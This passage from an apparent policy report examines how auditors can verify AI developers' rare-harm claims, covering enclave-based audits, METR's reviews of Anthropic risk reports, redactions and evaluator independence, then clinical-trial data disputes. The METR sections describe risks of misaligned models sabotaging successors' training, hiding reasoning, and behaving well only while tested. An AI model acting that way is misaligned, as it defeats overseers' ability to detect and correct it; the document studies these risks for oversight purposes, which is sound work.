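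3. Each side sends the enclave a random number, and the enclave combines the two into the master seed.
4. The model answers every prompt, the grader labels every answer, and the enclave counts the harmful ones.
5. The hardware signs the result, and the enclave erases the weights and prompts.

Asad and Grunseid measured the speed of MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on eight B200s. It produced 5,717 tokens a second with protection and 6,042 without. At the protected speed, 30 million outputs of 500 tokens would take about 30 days, or 5,800 GPU-hours. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for proofs, that is about $17,500, including less than $1,000 for the protection.

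The real cost would be higher. The replies in that test were about 2,000 tokens long, and shorter ones ran more slowly. The total is about $54,000 after adding a grader of the same size, 20% more time for short replies and a 27% loss of speed from the enclave's protections. B200s may rent for more than $3 an hour, but even at twice that price the run would cost far less than the $1.9 million estimated for proofs about a much smaller model. If the model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, generation alone would cost about $190,000.

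The auditor would receive a signed statement with the fingerprints of the weights, software, prompts and grader, along with the seed, the number of outputs and the number of harmful ones. The statement should also list any outputs that failed or timed out. If none of the outputs were harmful, the rule for clean runs gives an upper confidence bound of one in ten million on the rate of harmful outputs for that set of prompts.

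This result reveals very little about the model. A count between zero and 30 million carries at most 25 bits, so even malicious test code could not use it to smuggle out the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists "capability reconstruction" alongside model theft as a risk of outside access. A rival could attempt this by training an imitation on the 30 million replies, but the count alone is not enough to train one.

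The count will rarely be enough by itself, because somebody has to read the outputs that the grader flags. The enclave could encrypt the flagged exchanges so that only the auditor can open them, much as AVERI's staff decrypted the replies in the Gemini pilot. But the developer could not then dispute a verdict without seeing the prompt. The two sides could appoint a neutral reader in advance, or the auditor could reveal the disputed prompts and stop using them.

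Agents are harder to test inside a secure enclave. The enclave cannot let a model browse the web freely, because the model's requests could leak the auditor's prompts. The auditor would have to put simulated websites and tools inside the enclave, and the result would describe the agent's behavior in those simulations.

### The uses of a secret test set

When an auditor tests a model through an API, the developer can see the prompts. It may then train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, and those models will look safer than they are. If the developer never sees the prompts, the auditor can repeat the same test each time the model changes.

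Secret prompts can still be unrealistic. AILuminate's prompts deal with dangerous subjects, so a rate measured on them is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use. An auditor is also unlikely to have 30 million realistic prompts of its own. The developer could instead load its conversation logs into the enclave, which would pick prompts from them at random, but the auditor would have to trust the developer to provide complete logs. The auditor could also run its own secret prompts separately and report a second rate.

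Even a developer that never sees the prompts could test several versions of its model and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before publishing the top scorer. Auditors could detect this from a public log like the one Schnabl and colleagues propose, if it recorded every run, including unfinished ones. Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off, so the rules should also require a restarted run to use the same files and seed.

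### What the auditor still has to trust

The arrangement depends on the chip makers. If the secret numbers leak from a chip, or its maker mishandles the keys behind its certificates, somebody could sign a false result. The lowest layer of software in these processors is also closed, so outsiders cannot rebuild it and must trust the maker's description of what it does. Trask and colleagues point out that this layer is the same for every customer, which makes it hard to use against a single audit.

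Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each reader can decide which attestation to trust. A forger would then have to break every system to make all the results agree. Using several systems also increases the risk that the developer's weights are stolen, since a thief would need to break only one.

Researchers have shown that people with physical access to a machine can defeat the protection of current enclaves. The companies that sell the technology describe it more confidently. NVIDIA says its system protects data and model weights while the model is running, and *Double Blind Evals*, most of whose authors work at Google or OpenMined, says a cloud provider that inspected the memory could not recover readable data. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says a lasting fix requires changes to how processors encrypt memory. It notes that, in the meantime,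 machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack, and proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they run. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure users that an enclave is running in a particular data centre.

Guards who work for the company under audit give the auditor little reassurance. Google could protect the machine that ran the Gemini pilot from thieves, but AVERI had no comparable protection from Google. When a claim is disputed, the machine used to check it should be in a data centre that belongs to neither side, preferably with the auditor's own seals on it.

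The auditor also has to trust the software, because an attestation shows which program ran but not whether it was correct. A mistake in the counting code would produce a wrong result with a valid signature. Reviewing the code may well cost more than running it. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, which processes users' data on protected hardware, and its review left out the underlying platform based on AMD's enclaves. At $2,000 per person-day, a review of that length would cost $200,000, nearly four times the estimated cost of the run. Later runs would be cheaper if they used the same software.

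Finally, the audited model has to be the one that people use. The developer can show this by serving users from enclaves too, as Schnabl and colleagues propose. Wang and colleagues advise setting aside 15–25% more capacity for protected serving on a single H100. That would be a large expense for a popular chatbot but perhaps an acceptable one for a product aimed at laboratories or hospitals. The attestation would have to cover the standing instructions and filters as well as the weights, since a change to any of them could alter the rate of harmful replies. Every update would change the fingerprints, so users could see that the audit result no longer applied to the model answering them.

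## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and the terms of access

Auditors can use replays, proofs and enclaves to confirm that a developer counted events correctly, but some of the most serious risks involve events that have never happened. Nobody can sample 30 million cases of a model sabotaging its developer and causing a catastrophe, so Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues from many kinds of evidence that such a risk is at a certain level. Since 2025, METR has been reading the confidential evidence behind these reports and publishing its opinion of them.

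### How a review works

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means that a misaligned model acts on its own, for example by corrupting its successors' training data, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It then argued that each of nine routes from sabotage to catastrophe added little risk.

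METR's review began on August 20, 2025 and took about ten weeks. METR read the full risk report, including the passages Anthropic planned to remove before publication. It also saw a draft review by one of Anthropic's teams, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and internal evidence about how well Opus 4 could work on its own. It then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability.

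Anthropic first indicated that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report. METR's question prompted the discovery, but Anthropic's staff had to make it, so a developer that preferred its first answer could have repeated it.

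METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had conducted one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew of a problem and would mention it, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of revealing it, and 15 such interviews would have a 79% chance. Employees who volunteer when their employer asks are not a random sample, so the real chances could be lower.

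METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without writing out any reasoning about them. In that case, the model's written reasoning would be weaker evidence than Anthropic thought. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the company had scaled up training between models.

Two of METR's recommendations would also apply to a low-probability claim. METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, because finding none means little unless the company searched thoroughly. It also suggested testing the company's monitors on incidents people had already identified, which would give some idea of how many they miss.

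An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in between. The fixes improved the risk report, but the published counts don't show the report's original condition. In its next two reviews, METR assessed both the original and revised risk reports and explained the differences.

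### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the case for it

By March 2026 Anthropic was assessing Claude Opus 4.6, and it again rated the risk "very low but not negligible". For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the five passages it had removed from the public version and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the rating but had more doubts about the argument. It said it was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, since a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

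METR changed its mind after some of the exchanges, for reasons that readers cannot check. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for tasks that reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that staff had briefly looked over those by hand. After learning this and other details, METR downgraded its concern from significant to minor. The downgrade may be reasonable for an overall judgement, but a 4% gap is large for a claim about a rare event. If a model misbehaved in one of every 400,000 sessions in the unscanned 4%, and never elsewhere, its overall rate would be one in ten million.

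Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on covert side tasks, in which Opus 4.6 had scored worryingly well, had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the risk report contained errors nobody had noticed.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), from May, examined the claim that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field was very low. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The March review had criticised Anthropic for relying on this survey to show the limits of what the model could do.

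The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at one in a million. Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five individually and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so.

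METR pointed out that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose survey answers implied more risk, and that employees might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation. The survey also opened with a statement that it was a main input to the company's decision on whether the model had crossed a safety threshold. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "<1%". Even that option would be far too coarse for a low-probability claim such as one in ten million, which is 100,000 times smaller than 1%.

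METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish a "very low" risk rating, and that it would probably have disagreed with the rating on this evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the model had been public for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. A reviewer has no such public record before a release, so METR could have disagreed with the rating if Anthropic had made the same weak case for a new model.

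METR saw the survey questions, but Anthropic gave it only summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR had no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on employees, but a developer that wanted to mislead its reviewer could have supplied equally reassuring summaries.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August 2026 the question had shifted from whether AI could replace a junior researcher to how much it was speeding up Anthropic's research as a whole. In its public risk report, Anthropic described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two overall. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that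 one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The public wording was consistent with that figure, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers could not tell from it that the margin was 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then, which readers could not have inferred from the "low" rating alone.

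METR had much better evidence for this review than for the earlier ones, because it wrote the review alongside a separate investigation of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

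Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public part of the evidence is a combined benchmark score, which has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

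METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

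Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the benchmark analysis is only the case METR is allowed to make, and that a stronger one exists. He may be right, but the public cannot tell how much stronger it is. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. A second group of experts would be most useful for interpreting this kind of evidence, but they cannot see it.

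### Redactions a reviewer can vouch for

The redactions METR reviewed in October 2025 and March 2026 were in Anthropic's own risk reports, and Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the first set. METR judged whether the stated reasons for the redactions were true, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether the missing text affected its disagreements with the company.

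The 2025 redactions covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed between generations. METR found them justified. It said the only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned the scale-up in training and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and it persuaded Anthropic to say more about both in the public version.

In March, METR found that one of the passages marked as intellectual property contained none, although Anthropic had accurately described it as commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside. Overall, the redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions. An outsider who trusts METR therefore knows that the redactions contain nothing that would overturn the published argument.

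In November, Anthropic redacted METR's own text, and METR could not offer the same reassurance. It could say only that its conclusions relied heavily on information withheld from readers.

The British Parliament has tried to obtain the missing evidence. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full text of the assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the material was commercially sensitive. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by December 11. He argued that a good reason for not publishing material does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

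Byrne's argument is strong, because Anthropic has already shown the evidence to METR's staff and so accepts that some outsiders can read it safely. But it is harder to judge how many more people could read it before it leaks, and a committee of politicians may well have less practice than METR at protecting technical secrets. In the meantime, METR could publish a cryptographic commitment to the unredacted text. Anyone who later obtained a copy could then confirm that it was the version METR had finished.

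The reviewer of a low-probability claim should face fewer redactions, because a rival would learn far less from counts of outputs and harmful events than from data on what speeds up Anthropic's research.

### What "very low" leaves out

Anthropic's risk ratings, such as "very low", don't correspond to agreed probabilities. If a developer claims a rate below one in ten million and the true rate is one in a million, a run of 30 million outputs should contain about 30 harmful ones, which would refute the claim. No number of observations can refute "very low" unless the developer says beforehand what would count against it. METR made a similar complaint in March, noting that Anthropic had never specified how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave to suggest that it had dangerous goals.

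Risks described in words are also hard to add up. In the 2025 review, METR accepted that if each of the nine routes to catastrophe carried little risk, the total was low too. That is true if "little" means one in a million, because the total is then about nine in a million. But if it means 1%, the chance that at least one route leads to a catastrophe is about 8.6%, which few people would call low.

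The wording of the ratings also makes it hard to compare risk over time. METR read Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research as "very low" risk, although one passage it quotes from the risk report calls the risk "low for the time being". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with noticeably less conviction. A reader cannot tell from these words whether Anthropic thought the risk had risen. When the company changed its February rating for biological misuse from "very low" to "low", readers could see the direction of the change but not its size.

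A numerical estimate would also have problems when the evidence is an argument. To estimate the probability of catastrophic sabotage, an analyst might guess the chance that a model has dangerous goals, the chance that it could hide them, and the chance that it would then succeed, and multiply the three. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of ten, the product could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but an answer such as "one in 40,000" would look far more exact.

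A written judgement can also show which part of an argument is weak. METR grades each of the developer's main claims on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information, and whether METR agrees. In May, these separate grades let METR accept Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting Anthropic's argument for it. If METR had published only a probability, readers would not have known that its confidence came from its own tests and the model's public record. This matters because the next model will have no public record when Anthropic decides whether to release it.

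Developers can support a low-probability claim with both numbers and written arguments. Anthropic could define "very low" as a range, such as less than one in 10,000 per year, and still make its case in words. In its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, METR already gives a central figure, a range and an explanation of the doubts. A developer could likewise report how many harmful outputs it counted and present an argument about what it could not count, such as whether its test prompts resemble real use. A reviewer could then accept the count, find a significant problem with the grader, and remain uncertain about the prompts.

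### Working inside the company

Until the autumn of 2026, METR mostly reviewed what Anthropic sent it. On October 20, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, still done in the same way. Jurkovic and colleagues call this review relatively lightweight and expect different terms for future work.

The new terms grew out of a promise that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September to give outside evaluators continuous access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, made its own proposal for embedded assessments the same month.

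On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other evaluators, including the AI company Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and company equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools.

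An evaluator working inside the company can ask for files that nobody thought to send. For a low-probability claim, this could mean comparing the list of logs with the systems that actually run, or planting transcripts to test whether a search finds them. But evaluators still cannot replace the developer's count of harmful outputs with their own. Two and a half people working 40-hour weeks for eleven weeks have 1,100 hours in total, enough to read 66,000 outputs at one a minute if they did nothing else. If none were harmful, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate would be about one in 22,000, some 450 times the claimed rate.

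OpenAI has set up a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and has already responded to a complaint from Apollo about its scope. The scope largely determines which parts of a claim an embedded evaluator can check. For example, an evaluator who may examine only a company's alignment tests can question the grading but cannot find out whether the log of real conversations is complete.

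### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its November assessment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. He argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors. He also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

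The objection about authority is harder to answer than the one about social ties. People who understand these systems well enough to evaluate them also tend to know the people who build them, but METR said publicly in its May review that Anthropic had not made its case, which one would not expect from a captive reviewer. Good character does not help an evaluator who has lost access, however, and the fear of losing it could influence what evaluators investigate, even if nobody at the company mentions the possibility.

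In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says that companies do not make standardised claims about loss-of-control risk that an auditor could cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. If the evidence stays private, the public must rely on the opaque judgement of whoever saw it, and the field cannot develop standards. A low-probability claim with a defined event and a stated count avoids part of this problem, because outsiders can argue about the definition and the arithmetic without seeing the records.

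It would also help if two teams, such as METR and another evaluator, each rated a claim from the same evidence without consulting each other. The gap between their ratings would give readers some idea of how much a rating depends on the reviewer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has made the related point that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.

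### Who decides what the reviewers publish

Anthropic's rights over METR's text have varied between projects. For a short evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final wording. METR had more control over the text of its formal reviews.

| METR's work | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
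| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | No changes |
| Automated research review, May 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September 2026 | Review and editing | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Redaction and a veto | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

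A developer with a veto over publication can distort the record without changing a word of any review, because if it blocked every unfavourable review, only favourable ones would be published. In May, Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR said then that it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

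Without the right to disclose redactions, the November assessment would have looked to readers like a case built mainly on benchmark scores, and a sceptic could have dismissed it as poorly supported. An agreement for a low-probability claim should also list the items that the developer may never redact, including the number of outputs and events, the definition of the event, the stopping rule, and any request for evidence that the developer refused.

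### A voluntary deadline and a state law

Six AI companies have a voluntary deadline of December 31, 2026 to hire outside auditors. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep such a promise and still give its auditor very little access, or retain a veto over what the auditor publishes.

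California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require an audit either. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to do so. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

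The law lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted information for five years. A similar rule for auditors' reports would preserve the evidence in case a court or legislature later won the right to see it.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. A cautious company lawyer therefore has a reason to prefer "very low" to "below one in ten million", because prosecutors would find it much easier to prove the numerical claim false.

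## Clinical trial data sharing

Drug and device companies pay for many trials of their own products and keep the records, so people who doubt a company's claim that a harm is rare have to rely on what it releases. In four disputes, outsiders eventually got fuller data and could compare them with what the public had seen first.

Doctors in a clinical trial fill in case report forms, which describe each patient's condition at each visit. The drug company transfers the forms into data files, called individual participant data, and uses those to write a clinical study report for regulators. This report can run to thousands of pages and includes detailed tables and the protocol, the plan written before the trial began. A journal article summarizes the trial in a few pages. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes how Germany's drug assessment institute checked how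 fully each type of document reported trials. Study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items needed to judge a trial's methods and results, compared with 51% for public registry entries and 46% for journal articles.

### Rosiglitazone

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), in 1999 because it lowers blood sugar. The early trials were too small to show how it affected patients' hearts. By 2006 the drug's annual sales had reached about $3.3 billion.

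*Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (2007) pooled the results of 42 trials. Nissen and Wolski had no access to patients' records, so they used published totals for each trial. Of the 35 trials they took from GSK's online registry, 26 had never appeared in a journal.

The trials recorded 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 among 12,283 patients on other treatments or a placebo (0.59%). These totals misleadingly make the drug look slightly safer, because the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. In ADOPT, a large and long trial, patients on other drugs outnumbered those on rosiglitazone two to one. Long trials record more heart attacks, so ADOPT added a disproportionate number to the comparison group's total. Nissen and Wolski avoided this distortion by comparing the groups within each trial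 and then combining the comparisons. This gave an odds ratio of 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98), which for a rare event means that patients on rosiglitazone were about 43% more likely to have a heart attack.

Nissen and Wolski warned that reclassifying a few events could change the result. How analysts handle trials without events could also change it. In a larger set of 54 rosiglitazone trials, *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* counts 15 in which no patient had a major cardiovascular event and 21 in which such events occurred in only one group. If one of 200 patients on the drug has a heart attack and none of 100 patients in the comparison group does, the odds ratio is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, which makes the ratio about 1.5. According to *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, the increase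 in heart attacks lost statistical significance when other researchers applied different corrections.

Nissen and Wolski urged GSK to give its source data to an academic centre. GSK later let outside researchers apply for participant data. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020) analysed this data for 33 trials with 21,156 patients. For 29 of these trials, the researchers could compare the participant data with GSK's earlier summaries. The participant data contained more heart attacks than the summaries in 26 trials and fewer cardiovascular deaths in five.

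In the fuller data, the odds ratio for heart attacks on rosiglitazone was 1.17, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.51, so an increase was plausible but unproven. When Wallach and colleagues added summaries from 103 other trials, the odds ratio fell to 1.09. The evidence was stronger for heart failure, which regulators had already warned about, with 122 cases on rosiglitazone and 80 in the comparison groups, an odds ratio of 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09). In trials that had both the fuller data and summaries, the two sources gave broadly similar odds ratios, presumably because the summaries had missed heart attacks in both groups.

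European regulators suspended the drug in 2010. The FDA instead restricted it, then lifted the restrictions in 2013 after an analysis of a large trial called RECORD. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that RECORD had found no increase in heart attacks, and that a Duke University institute confirmed this when it rechecked the data at the FDA's request. Wallach and colleagues note that many critics had faulted how RECORD was run.

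### Study 329

Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine on teenagers with major depression. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, ran the trial in the 1990s. A 2001 journal article reported that the drug was safe and effective.

In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data on paroxetine (*Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*). That year GSK agreed in a lawsuit to post details of all its trials online (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012, *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*). Nissen and Wolski later found unpublished rosiglitazone trials in GSK's online registry.

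*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol. Patients' scores on a depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. Chance could easily explain the 1.6-point difference, which was well short of the four points the protocol treated as meaningful. The only positive results in the 2001 article were for four outcomes that the protocol had not mentioned.

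The reanalysis also differed from the original analysis on the drug's harms. The table shows how many patients each source recorded as having suicidal or self-injurious behaviour.

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine, an older drug (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The company's coding dictionary classed most of these events as "emotional lability", a term that suggests mood swings. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the trial doctors' original words with MedDRA, the standard dictionary, which has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They also counted events from the period when patients were coming off the drug.

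The 2001 article grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system", and counted 115 such events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Headaches and dizziness made up 54 of the paroxetine events and 50 of the placebo events. Excluding them leaves 61 and 15, which raises the ratio from less than two to about four. The article also left out any type of event that affected fewer than 5% of patients. It reported 265 adverse events on paroxetine in total, compared with 338 in the company's study report and 481 in the reanalysis.

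Coding choices like these can decide whether a reader sees a danger. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, a split of five patients to one could easily arise by chance (p = 0.21), while a split of 11 to two would rarely do so (p = 0.02). Le Noury and colleagues ran no such tests on the harms because they knew of no valid way to interpret the results. They say that other coding decisions, especially about three of the patients, would give different figures from theirs. They also acknowledge that doubts about the 2001 article had brought some of them together. To limit bias, they coded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and they made the data available to others.

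The study report was itself incomplete. GSK let the team see the case report forms, about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote desktop so cumbersome that effectively one person had to do the work. The team therefore checked the forms of only 93 of the 275 patients. For the 31 of these patients on paroxetine, the forms recorded 159 adverse events, while the study report listed 136. At least 1,000 pages were missing.

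Reviewers still have to decide how to treat old trials with problems like these. *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such trials influenced its estimates.

### Oseltamivir

Governments stockpiled oseltamivir, sold as Tamiflu, because they believed it would prevent complications of influenza and keep people out of hospital. The United States alone had bought nearly $1.5 billion worth before the 2009 pandemic. Doshi and colleagues traced most of these claims to a single 2003 analysis of ten trials that Roche, the drug's manufacturer, had conducted. The FDA had concluded that the same trials did not show a reduction in complications.

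Doshi and his co-authors were updating a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. In December 2009 Roche publicly promised to release full study reports for the ten trials within days. It then supplied about 3,200 pages, without the trial protocols, and over the next year and a half gave several reasons for sending no more. It pointed out that the reviewers had refused to sign its confidentiality agreement, which would have barred them from revealing that the agreement existed, and it questioned their independence. Later it told them they already had all the detail they needed, and that detailed review was a job for regulators.

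The reviewers obtained tens of thousands more pages from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) through a freedom of information request. These pages described serious adverse events that the journal articles had not reported. They also gave the reviewers a better idea of how many trials existed, which nobody could have learned from the published trials alone.

Roche eventually released the full reports, and the Cochrane group used them instead of journal articles for *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014). The drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours but made no detectable difference to hospital admissions. Patients who took it had fewer reported cases of pneumonia, but this benefit did not appear in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form.

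The dispute continued after the review. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes general agreement that the drug shortens symptoms in healthy people by up to a day. It adds that no randomised trials on severe outcomes were available to pool, while observational studies consistently suggested fewer deaths among severely ill patients. The existing trials had not been designed to test whether the drug prevents severe outcomes, so their complete records could not settle that question.

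### Medtronic's bone growth protein

Medtronic sells rhBMP-2, a protein surgeons use to help vertebrae fuse. In 2006 researchers began to report side effects that earlier studies had not mentioned, and in 2008 the FDA warned of life-threatening complications when surgeons used the product in the neck. *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2* reports that a US Senate inquiry found Medtronic had been heavily involved in drafting and editing journal articles by its consultants.

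In August 2011 Medtronic agreed to share its data through the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, which chose teams at the University of York in England and Oregon Health & Science University to analyse them independently. Both teams received the records of the same 2,091 patients in 17 trials. Neither learned the other's methods or findings until after publication in June 2013, and both sent any questions for Medtronic through a coordinator. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) compared the results. The table gives relative risks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A relative risk above 1 means the outcome was more common with rhBMP-2.

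| | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion at 24 months | 1.14 (1.03–1.25), all types of surgery | 1.05 (0.88–1.24) and 1.16 (0.96–1.41), two types of surgery |
| Cancer at 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98–6.00) |
| Cancer at up to 48 months | 1.98 (0.86–4.54) | 1.82 (0.84–3.95) |
| Conclusion on benefit | More fusion, but too little pain relief to matter | No proven advantage over a bone graft |

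Both approaches were defensible. York combined all types of surgery after finding no evidence that the effect differed between them. Oregon analysed each type separately, which left fewer patients in each analysis and made a small benefit harder to detect.

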